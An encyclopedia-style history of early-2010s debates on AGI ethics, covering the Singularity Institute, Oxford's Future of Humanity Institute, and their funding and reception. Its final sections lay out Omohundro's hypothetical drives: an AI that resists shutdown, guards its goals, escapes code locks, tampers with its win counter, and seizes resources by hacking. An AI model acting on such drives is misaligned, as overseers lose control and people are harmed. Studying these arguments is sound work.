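# The ethics of artificial general intelligence in the early 2010s: the Singularity Institute, other groups, and their reception by AGI researchers

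## What did the ethics of artificial general intelligence mean around 2010?

The ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI) deals with how people should design, control and treat machines that can learn and solve problems across most domains at roughly the human level or above. No such machine existed around 2010. Most of the people who wrote about the subject belonged to a few small groups: the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; the transhumanist societies, whose members hoped to improve human beings through technology; and a community of computer scientists trying to build AGI. They agreed that such a machine was possible and that how it behaved would matter, but they agreed on little else.

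### How general intelligence became a minority interest

The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted to build a thinking machine with abilities comparable to a person's. Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel (2012) name two of the attempts that followed in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the theory of AGI. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to simulate human thought with the General Problem Solver, and Japan ran its Fifth Generation computer project in the 1980s. Both fell far short of their aims. Most AI researchers concluded that the field had been too ambitious and turned to single domains and single mental functions, where progress was easier to measure.

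Many of them thought this was an improvement. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the field's standard textbook, welcomed a discipline that based its claims on theorems and experiments instead of intuition. Wang and Goertzel, who each led an AGI project, acknowledged that specialised AI had produced useful things, but they thought the field was fragmented, with no obvious way to combine the pieces into one intelligent system.

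Existing AI programs lacked general intelligence. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not play checkers. Bostrom directed the Oxford institute, and Yudkowsky was the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher. Their chapter circulated in draft before Cambridge University Press published it in 2014. They compared such programs to animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does, while a human can learn to do both by watching.

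The minority that kept to the older aim needed a name for it. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used the term for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

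About 40 researchers attended a first AGI workshop in 2006, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online guide to the field that Wang still updates. Mainstream AI researchers did not share their view of intelligence as a single whole, so they started their own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009. They never settled on a common design, and even "general" meant different things in different projects. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can run, covers every computable problem. Wang's own system, NARS, can try any problem it can represent but may not solve it. Wang and Goertzel wrote that the researchers shared a habit of treating AI as one problem and a belief that work on it could start at once. The general-purpose systems of the 2020s grew out of deep learning, a mainstream technique, and Wang still objects when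 people equate that work with AGI.

The belief that AGI was within reach made its ethics seem urgent, but people could be interested in the dangers without sharing that belief. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller (2014) argued that even a small probability of human extinction is enough to justify concern, just as a passenger who put the chance of a crash at 3% would get off the plane. The comparison is fair, but nobody knew how to estimate the probability for AGI.

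### Three problems under one name

Writers of the period often conflated three problems: how a machine should decide moral cases, how to keep a very capable machine from doing harm, and whether people could owe a machine moral treatment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with a bank whose mortgage software rejects black applicants, then discuss the rights of digital minds, and finish with superintelligence. The problems are distinct. A machine could handle every bedside dilemma as a good nurse would and still be dangerous in charge of a power grid, and a machine that never hurt anyone might itself suffer.

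Machine ethics, a young academic field, dealt with moral cases. In *Machine Ethics*, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson distinguished it from the ethics of people who use machines. In machine ethics, the machine is given ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving dilemmas, and makes its own decisions. The Andersons' *Robot Be Good* discussed an everyday example, robots that assist the elderly. If a patient refuses the tablets such a robot brings her, it has to accept the refusal, ask again in an hour, or call the doctor, and each choice involves weighing her freedom against her health.

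The Singularity Institute and its allies worked mostly on the danger from very capable machines. In a summary of its concerns, the institute described its task as working out how to make the consequences of rapidly improving AI good. It expected trouble from machines that were indifferent to people and would use the resources people live on for other purposes. It dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction.

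### Keeping a capable machine from doing harm

A designer can make a toaster safe by thinking about bread and heat. If somebody puts a cloth in it, the cloth may burn, because the toaster's purpose exists only in the designer's head. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that this approach had already stopped working with Deep Blue. Its programmers could not write down a good move for every position, because there are too many positions, and a machine that played only the moves they thought good would have played no better than they did. So the programmers gave up predicting the moves and instead relied on predicting that the moves would lead to won games.

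An AGI that acts in situations its designers never imagined would need the same kind of assurance, with "does not harm humans" replacing "wins at chess". To give that assurance, an inspector would have to examine what the machine is trying to do, because nobody could check every action it might take. The analogy is imperfect because chess has an exact rule for what counts as a win, and nobody had a comparable definition of harm.

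Researchers described what a machine is trying to do with a utility function, a term borrowed from economics and decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent acts to make that number as large as possible. A car's navigation system works roughly like this. Suppose it scores routes only by travel time, with shorter times scoring higher. The motorway takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 80 minutes with probability 0.2 because of jams, so on average it takes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 minutes. The back road always takes 45. The system chooses the motorway, even if the driver loves the view from the back road, because the score doesn't include views. Bill Hibbard (2012), in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, gave a more general version for AGI, in which the function takes the whole history of an agent's actions and observations and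 returns a number between 0 and 1. The agent gives less weight to numbers further in the future.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. A commuter runs for the bus to get to work, and she may want to get to work only to feed her children. Nobody had to give her the goal of catching the bus, because it followed from her other goals. Hibbard used Bostrom's example of an AI whose only final goal is to compute pi, which gives it a use for more computers and a reason to remove anything that threatens it. Hibbard disliked the expression "instrumental goals" because the utility function already contains the agent's whole motivation, and he preferred "unintended instrumental actions".

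An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves the design of AI, so that each improvement speeds the next. A machinist who uses a lathe to make parts for a more accurate lathe is doing something similar, except that the lathe never takes over the designing. In a hard takeoff the explosion goes so fast that people have no time to correct its course, as when a pan of fat catches fire before the cook can reach the lid. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, list three ways in which a sudden jump could happen:

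- a conceptual breakthrough lets AGIs run on far less hardware;
- AGIs on fast hardware develop still faster hardware;
- an AGI crosses a threshold of intelligence beyond which it can improve its own software at increasing speed.

An intelligence explosion need not be a hard takeoff, because a self-reinforcing process can still take fifty years. Much of the disagreement between the Singularity Institute and AGI researchers was about speed.

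Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's name for a superhuman AI whose designers give it goals that are good for humans from the start, and which keeps those goals as it changes itself. Parents hiring a babysitter can put a camera in the living room or look for someone who cares about the child. Friendly AI is like the sitter who cares, except that she must also keep caring after she becomes far cleverer than the parents.

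### Whether people could owe a machine anything

Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, as a person does and a rock does not. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed two properties that might confer it: sentience, the capacity to feel, and sapience, a set of higher abilities such as self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. On this view, a sentient AI would have about the same moral status as a mouse, and one that also had the sapience of a normal adult would have full human status. Its material and artificial origin would not lower its status, provided that its functioning and experience were the same as those of a biological being. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, had already compared "carbon-chauvinism" to racism. Almost everything depends on the condition about functioning and experience, because none of these principles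 helps anyone find out whether a computer can feel. Even if a computer could feel, it would be unclear, for example, how to measure a prison sentence for a digital copy of a human mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain. The copy would experience a four-year sentence as four thousand years if the term were measured in ordinary time, but would be released after a day and a half if it were measured in the copy's own time.

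Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote about emulations, programs that copy the functional structure of a particular brain. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes him as saying that one should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". In an example reported in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, someone who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. The analogy is workable for emulations because each has an original to compare it with, but it gives little guidance about an AI that programmers write from scratch. Müller raised a doubt that also applies to such AIs. If only something that can feel pleasure and pain can have real goals, then people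 would owe ethical treatment to any AI that has goals.

### Precursors, and a disagreement about order

Most of these ideas are older than the groups that made them known. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers usually omit that condition, as James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good made human survival depend on building the machine early. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, on the design of benevolent goal systems, and Hibbard published "Super-Intelligent Machines", a column in a computer graphics newsletter.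 Hibbard wrote a note on the column's error in 2012. Bostrom's *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, first published in 2003, held that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, but that its designers would have to choose its original motives. Goertzel's essays include "Thoughts on AI Morality" (2002) and "Encouraging a Positive Transcension" (2004), and J. Storrs Hall published "Ethics for Artificial Intellects" and the book *Beyond AI* in 2007. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces many of the ideas of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel to the extropians, a mailing list that began in 1991.

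Muehlhauser's timeline also shows Good on both sides of the question that divided the field around 2010, whether people should work out a machine's aims before building it. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which suggests working out the aim beforehand. By 1982 he had noted that philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years, and he did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it about ethics.

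The Singularity Institute wanted a theory of safety before anyone built an AGI. If a hard takeoff was likely, the first serious failure might be final, leaving no chance to learn from it. Goertzel and Wang expected to learn about safety by building AGI systems. Nobody knew what form an AGI would take, which made it hard to develop a theory of its safety in advance. Even Müller, who had helped to organise a conference on the risks, feared that such work could look more like theological speculation than science. Wang concluded that many crucial safety problems remained open and that AGI research should speed up to solve them. He kept that advice in his guide when he revised it in February 2026.

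## Which groups worked on it, and who paid for them?

The Singularity Institute began as an attempt to build an AGI as soon as possible, though by 2010 it wanted a theory of safety before anyone built one. In January 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, posted *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for reaching the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than human ones take over technological progress. *The Plan to Singularity* described the technologies and resources this would require and proposed an institution to do the work. He founded it that July with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, a couple who provided the first funding. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, they stated its purpose on their tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the founders had safety in mind from the start, but they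 saw it as a feature of the machine and not as a reason to delay building it.

Yudkowsky had planned for a whole AI industry working in the open. Once the institute existed, he decided instead on a private team that would write a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself. In 2001 the institute started work on a programming language, Flare, which it gave up in 2003.

Yudkowsky later decided that even in June 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, he had not really believed that the project could fail. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. From then on he held that nobody should go ahead without knowing positively that it was safe, and that he himself was not ready to write code. He wrote this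 account six years later, but the end of Flare in 2003 fits his dates.

### Silicon Valley and the Singularity Summits

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and in February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a drive the following winter to match donations up to $100,000, and he joined the advisory board in February 2006. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, and Robert Zahra gave $123,000.

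The institute's most visible activity was the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started at Stanford University in May 2006. Kurzweil, whose books had made the Singularity famous, sat on the institute's board from 2007 to 2010. The Summit ran every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. It was free until 2008, when the institute began to sell tickets and take sponsors, and by 2010 it brought in slightly more than it cost.

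The speakers were a mixed group, so the list of them is a poor guide to who supported the institute's ideas. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, a critic of human enhancement, spoke at the first Summit. Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, spoke in 2009, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they founded the AI company DeepMind. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker spoke in 2012. Goertzel, who spoke at several Summits, praised the institute for inviting people who disagreed with it.

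### The OpenCog partnership

For a short time the institute helped pay for OpenCog, an open-source AGI system that Goertzel started in 2008 from software his company Novamente had written. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) recalled that Novamente and the institute both provided seed funding and that the institute was "instrumental in getting OpenCog off the ground". Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, supported eleven interns on the project in the summer of 2008.

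Goertzel also held the title of Director of Research at the institute, from September 2007 according to the *Timeline*. Despite the title, he directed only OpenCog, and other people ran the rest of the institute's research. The two sides occasionally discussed working in a more unified way but never did. They had different ideas about what research was for. In September 2008, a few months after the institute had helped launch an AGI project, its best-known researcher published an essay explaining why he was not ready to write AGI code.

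The partnership faded after Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar early in 2009. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up his title, which no longer described any of his work. He stayed on as an adviser while publicly arguing with the institute about the need for a proof of safety. He described the episode as ordinary for a small start-up.

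By October 2010, as Goertzel noted, the institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work. The institute had originally set out to speed up AI, but by 2011 it was withholding ideas that might do so. When an outsider remarked that year that it had no patents or commercial products, the staff answered that releasing generally useful knowledge about building AGI could be dangerous, since their mission was to see a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. He suggested that they sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. They broadly disagreed, but said that they were still discussing the question and might change their minds.

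### LessWrong as recruiter and publisher

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote most of his work for a general audience on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human thinking that the economist Robin Hanson had started. The Future of Humanity Institute sponsored the blog, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog on the same subject where anyone could post. The Singularity Institute maintained the site, and its salaried staff wrote much of the core content.

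LessWrong brought the institute people before it brought research. In 2009 the institute began a Visiting Fellows programme, which gave people room and board for weeks or months while they worked with the staff. Many of the fellows had first heard of the institute through LessWrong. Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began in 2010, helped bring in donors. In later surveys, at least four of the institute's major donors of 2013 named it as an early point of contact.

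Researchers also used the site to publish work that had no obvious journal. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported more than fifty pieces of original research posted there since 2008, mostly in decision theory, logic and philosophy. Wei Dai published his "updateless" decision theory there, for example, and Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna, posted on how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The same newsletter announced that Fallenstein had become a research associate of the institute. A blog allowed quick publication and a lot of comment, but no editor had to approve the work, and the commenters mostly shared the writers' assumptions.

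### Budgets and staff

The institute was small. Its gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, and in November of that year an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly a fifth of that sum. The institute promoted her, and in 2010 she became chief operating officer. For the following years ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives these figures from tax filings:

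| Year | Donations | Programme income | Sales of assets | Total revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |

Programme income came mostly from the Summit, so it almost disappeared in 2013, when the institute no longer owned the event. The asset sales of 2012 and 2013 probably include the price of the Summit.

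Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Singularity Institute staff in February 2011. Karnofsky (2011) recorded four full-time employees: Yudkowsky on about $80,000 a year, Vassar on $60,000, Willey on $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon on $36,000. The institute also had a changing group of fellows, most of whom received only room and board, while a few also received $1,500 a month. The staff estimated total costs at about $500,000 a year, but the institute spent well over that in 2011.

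They also told Karnofsky that Thiel had given $250,000 over the past year, which would be about a third of the donations in the 2010 filing. The staff said that another supporter, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had not found one. In the winter of 2010–11, he and Edwin Evans, another entrepreneur, matched donations up to $125,000. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Thiel's foundation, Tallinn and Evans among the donors who have given it at least $500,000 since 2000.

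In 2011, the institute's staff said that they had no immediate plans for more money. They thought that a project to build a Friendly AI could eventually cost several million dollars a year, but that the groundwork and the right team had to come first. Karnofsky was not persuaded that they had the right team or approach.

### The sale of the Summit and the turn to mathematics

Luke Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November. In 2011 the institute held a Summit in New York and a smaller one in Salt Lake City, ran a one-week camp and a ten-week camp on rational thinking, and signed up seven research associates, according to its *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. Over the next year it gave up most of these activities. In 2012 its training in rational thinking moved to a separate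 organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Vassar left the same year to start MetaMed, a medical research company, with Tallinn as a partner and $500,000 from Thiel.

In December 2012 Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, bought the Summit. The institute put most of the money into a separate fund for a future team of Friendly AI researchers. It said it had also agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, though accounts of the deal often include the name in the sale. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013, after what it called "much discussion and market research".

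Muehlhauser told donors that the institute had largely spent twelve years building a movement, and that this mission was now "Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Much of its research up to then had been on strategic questions, such as when AGI might arrive, how fast it might improve itself and what people could do about it. In November 2012 the institute instead brought four people together for a week to work on one mathematical problem. It listed them as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. The organisers mostly wanted to find out how large such a team should be and whether it could make any progress on the problem. The participants thought their results were worth one to three papers.

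More workshops of this kind followed in 2013, and mathematics became the institute's main work. In its *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), MIRI had planned to "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent" for a Friendly AI team in the coming months. Its tax filings show that recruitment was slow at first. Spending fell by almost half in 2013, partly because there was no Summit to pay for, but wages also fell, from about $428,000 to $301,000. The institute had not yet hired the research team it had saved up for. It ended the year with a surplus of about a million dollars and enough in reserve to cover two and a half years at that rate of spending.

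### What the institute published in 2012

The institute kept count of its own papers. *Three new papers on AI risk* (2012), a post on LessWrong, lists five peer-reviewed publications by its researchers and associates for the years 2000 to 2011, four of them by Yudkowsky. The post forecast eight for 2012 alone. Four of those slipped into later years because academic publishers were slow, among them the chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Other papers took their place, and a later update to the post gives the final list for 2012, which again comes to eight. Research fellows, who were on the staff, wrote or co-wrote four of them:

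- Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on what evolution implies about the difficulty of creating AI, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*;
- Kaj Sotala on the advantages of digital minds, in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*;
- Sotala on merging several minds into one, in the same journal;
- Stuart Armstrong and Sotala on the record of past predictions about AI, in the proceedings of a conference named Beyond AI.

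Research associates, who had other jobs or were studying, accounted for the other four:

- Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox on safety engineering for AGI, in the philosophy journal *Topoi*;
- Daniel Dewey on decisions and causal models, at AGI-12, that year's AGI conference;
- Bill Hibbard on avoiding unintended AI behaviours, also at AGI-12;
- Hibbard on decision support for safe AI design, at the same conference.

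Eight papers in a year is respectable for an organisation of this size, but the list makes the institute's record look somewhat better than it was. Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of the four staff papers, and the institute only hired him late in 2012. Hibbard became an associate in December, after finishing both of his papers. The paper on predictions used a database of 257 forecasts collected by institute researchers, and MIRI later added a notice to the paper's summary that an error in the dataset had affected the findings. The institute used a broader count of eleven new research publications when it asked donors for money that winter.

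### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in November 2005 within Oxford's philosophy faculty and its James Martin 21st Century School. The school was created with a gift from James Martin, a computer entrepreneur. Because the institute was part of Oxford, it had the university's name, premises and access to academic grants from the start. Its researchers included Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and the philosopher Toby Ord.

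AI was only one of the institute's subjects. It also studied engineered pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology as possible existential risks, which Bostrom had defined in 2002 as risks that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Its other subjects included human enhancement and biases in human judgement. The work on biases attracted money from business. In 2014 the insurer Amlin began a joint project with the institute on the dangers of insurers relying on similar risk models.

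Between 2008 and 2010 the Oxford institute's staff wrote 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters, about eleven times as many publications as the peer-reviewed ones the Singularity Institute counted for its first twelve years. The comparison is rough, because most of the Oxford work was not about AI and not every chapter was peer-reviewed, but it gives an idea of how much a university base helped. The Oxford institute was also less committed to a single forecast. Its researchers treated AGI as potentially the largest of several dangers and spent much of their time on how to reason about events that have never happened.

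### Transhumanist societies and the newer risk institutes

Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and it took the name Humanity+ in 2008. It was a membership society funded by dues and donations, and it mainly held conferences and published a magazine. The Singularity Institute sponsored its conferences in 2004 and 2005. Its members were interested in AGI mainly as a way to extend human abilities and lifespans. The society had no single position on AGI safety. Its chairman in 2010, Goertzel, wanted to build AGI and study its ethics as he went along.

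In 2004 Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes set up the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank whose fellows mostly held jobs elsewhere. Hughes ran it from Connecticut and made it more political. He wanted governments to make new technologies safe and available to everyone, while many transhumanists preferred to leave this to the market. The institute published the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal that had begun in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The journal published Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks at a time when few philosophy journals would have considered such work, though AI researchers were unlikely to read a transhumanist journal.

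Two more organisations were founded at the end of the period. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who had both trained in risk research, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011. Its members worked from different cities on small grants and donations. They used the methods of engineering risk analysis, breaking a disaster down into the events that must happen first and estimating the probability of each. An early result was a 2013 study of how Russia and the United States might start a nuclear war by mistake. AI was on their list of risks, but they wanted to compare it with the others before deciding how much attention it deserved.

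The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, with seed money from Tallinn. They wanted established scientists to look at extreme risks from technology, including AI, engineered organisms and climate change. The centre was famous before it did any research. In November 2012 CNET covered its launch in an article headlined "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk", which the Singularity Institute passed on to its supporters. Until 2014 the centre consisted mainly of its founders, an impressive list of advisers and a series of public lectures.

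### The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures

Mainstream AI researchers looked into the subject once, on their own initiative. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. In 2008 he set up a panel on long-term AI futures, with the computer scientist Bart Selman as co-chair. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. One group discussed the pace of progress and the loss of control over AI systems, another disruptions that might come sooner, and a third ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when a machine makes a decision.

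In the panel's interim report of August 2009, the members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control, and they suggested that AI researchers explain to the public why they thought radical outcomes unlikely. They also wanted more research into how to understand and verify what complex computer systems will do, so as to reduce unexpected behaviour. The Singularity Institute was asking for a similar kind of assurance, although the panel had ordinary software in mind.

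The report shows what a group of leading AI researchers thought in 2009, and they knew the technology of the time far better than most people at the Singularity Institute. It is weaker evidence about the long term, because the members met for a weekend, published no probabilities and did not examine the arguments for an intelligence explosion in any detail. They also said that people should define "intelligence explosion" better.

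### Researchers on their own

Some of the most active writers on AGI safety belonged to none of these groups, or only loosely to one. They needed little other funding because universities or companies paid for their time, or they covered it themselves.

Hibbard was an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's space science centre. His paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* won the Singularity Institute's $1,000 prize at AGI-12 for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI. Steve Omohundro had been a computer science professor at the University of Illinois and ran a small company, Self-Aware Systems. He spoke at the Summit in 2007, and at the first full AGI conference in 2008 he presented a paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to have. Mark Waser, a software developer, presented papers at AGI-10 and AGI-11 and explicitly offered his own theory of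 ethics as a simpler and safer alternative to Friendly AI. Yampolskiy taught computer science at the University of Louisville and had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute.

The AGI conferences mattered more to Omohundro and Waser than any institute did. There they could make their case about safety directly to people who were designing AGI systems. They did not have that chance at the Summit, which had a general audience.

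### The same people in several places

Several people were involved in more than one group, so a reader who counted organisations would overestimate the number of people. Bostrom founded or co-founded three of the groups and advised a fourth. *Introduction by the Blog Author* (2013), a short profile of MIRI, lists him on its advisory board with Thiel, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. While Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute, he sat on the board of Humanity+ under Goertzel, who also advised the Singularity Institute. Tallinn gave money to both the Singularity Institute and the Cambridge centre.

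The groups also overlapped in who wrote their papers and where they presented them. Two of the four staff papers on the Singularity Institute's 2012 list had a co-author from the Future of Humanity Institute. AGI-12 took place in Oxford alongside a meeting on the impacts of AGI, where Shulman of the Singularity Institute also spoke. Bárász was both a donor and a researcher. He was one of eight donors who put up $115,000 to match other people's gifts in the winter of 2012. He had taken part in the mathematics workshop that November, and he became a research associate in December.

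When two of these groups agreed about AGI, their agreement was often not independent, because the same few people had talked to each other, published together and in some cases paid for each other's work. But they did not all think alike. The Singularity Institute held that an AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. Bostrom advised the institute and wrote with its staff, but Goertzel named him among the knowledgeable people who did not accept this view.

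## Why did the Singularity Institute expect general AI to be dangerous by default?

The Singularity Institute expected an AGI to destroy most of what people value unless its designers gave it the right goals, even if nobody meant any harm. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opened the institute's own summary of the case with Good's intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon made the case more fully in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), a chapter in an academic volume on the singularity, and they relied heavily on Omohundro and Bostrom. Put together from these writers' texts, the argument has six premises:

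1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals efficiently in many domains. This is a definition.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself, keep its goal, improve itself and acquire resources. Omohundro derived this from economic theory.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom argued for this on philosophical grounds.
4. People have a significant chance of building human-level AI this century. The support comes from trends in computing and a good deal of guesswork.
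5. Human-level AI could lead, perhaps quickly, to machines far more capable than humanity. The support comes from the advantages of software over brains.
6. Nobody knows how to write down goals that protect everything people value. The support comes from the failure of moral philosophers to agree on a formula.

A machine with superhuman abilities and some other goal would then use up what people need to live, or remove people because they might interfere. Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that "the default outcome from advanced AI is human extinction". By "default" they meant what happens if nobody solves the problem of goals first. They gave no probability for the argument as a whole. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, which he did not.

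### Intelligence as optimisation

Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence using Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering the world towards outcomes the agent prefers. Deep Blue could do this only on a chessboard, so it had little intelligence by this definition. "Efficient" means that an agent is more intelligent if it achieves the same results with fewer resources. A program that does better only because it runs on a bigger computer has gained what their chapter calls optimisation power, but it is no more intelligent.

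The definition leaves out wisdom and kindness. Anyone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence will find it odd to call a ruthless planner highly intelligent, but refusing to call it that doesn't make it safer. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller objected that intelligence may not have a single scale, in which case calling a general AI "intelligent" does little to predict what it will do. He was probably right about the scale, but the institute's argument still works without one if machines surpass people at the particular skills that determine who gets their way. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed manufacturing, harvesting resources, scientific discovery, social skill and strategy.

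### Omohundro's chess robot

At the 2008 AGI conference, Omohundro argued that even a chess robot could be dangerous. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal in the world. The goal could be anything, and the designers could use neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

If the robot's only goal is to win at chess, a better algorithm would help it in every future game, so few actions could be more valuable to it than improving its own software. A mistake that changed its goal would also do harm in every future game. The robot therefore has reason to study itself closely and state its goal clearly before it changes anything. Omohundro thought it hopeless to prevent self-improvement by locking the machine out of its own code, because a capable machine would treat the lock as a problem to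 solve and might build a second program to do the forbidden work.

If the robot also plays checkers, it needs consistent preferences to weigh one game against the other. Omohundro illustrated inconsistency with a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive round in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro used the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, to argue that an agent with no such weaknesses for others to exploit must behave as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function, weighted by probabilities that it updates on the evidence. Business competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for all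 of its weaknesses, so Omohundro expected self-improving machines to end up close to the rational agent of economics.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought this pressure toward consistent beliefs was weaker. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by holding inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of sorting them out.

The next step is that a machine with a utility function has reason to protect it. If an arsonist managed to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would go on to destroy what it now values. Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

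- the utility function might, perversely, reward the machine for changing it;
- a rarely used part of the function might cost more to store than it is worth;
- the machine might add a taste for revenge and show it to its rivals, to deter them from attacking. Shulman had suggested this one.

He also considered a chess robot that could cheat by changing the number on its internal win counter instead of playing. This would achieve its goal if the goal were to raise that number, but not if it were to win actual games.

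A robot can't win any more games once somebody switches it off, so it has reason to protect itself by stopping people from doing so. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this argument, whereas people at his earlier lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

The last drive is to acquire resources, because space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. A machine whose only goal is chess has no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot could also use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and it might break into computers or rob banks to get what it lacks. It would also benefit from copying itself and spreading out the copies, so that losing any one of them mattered less.

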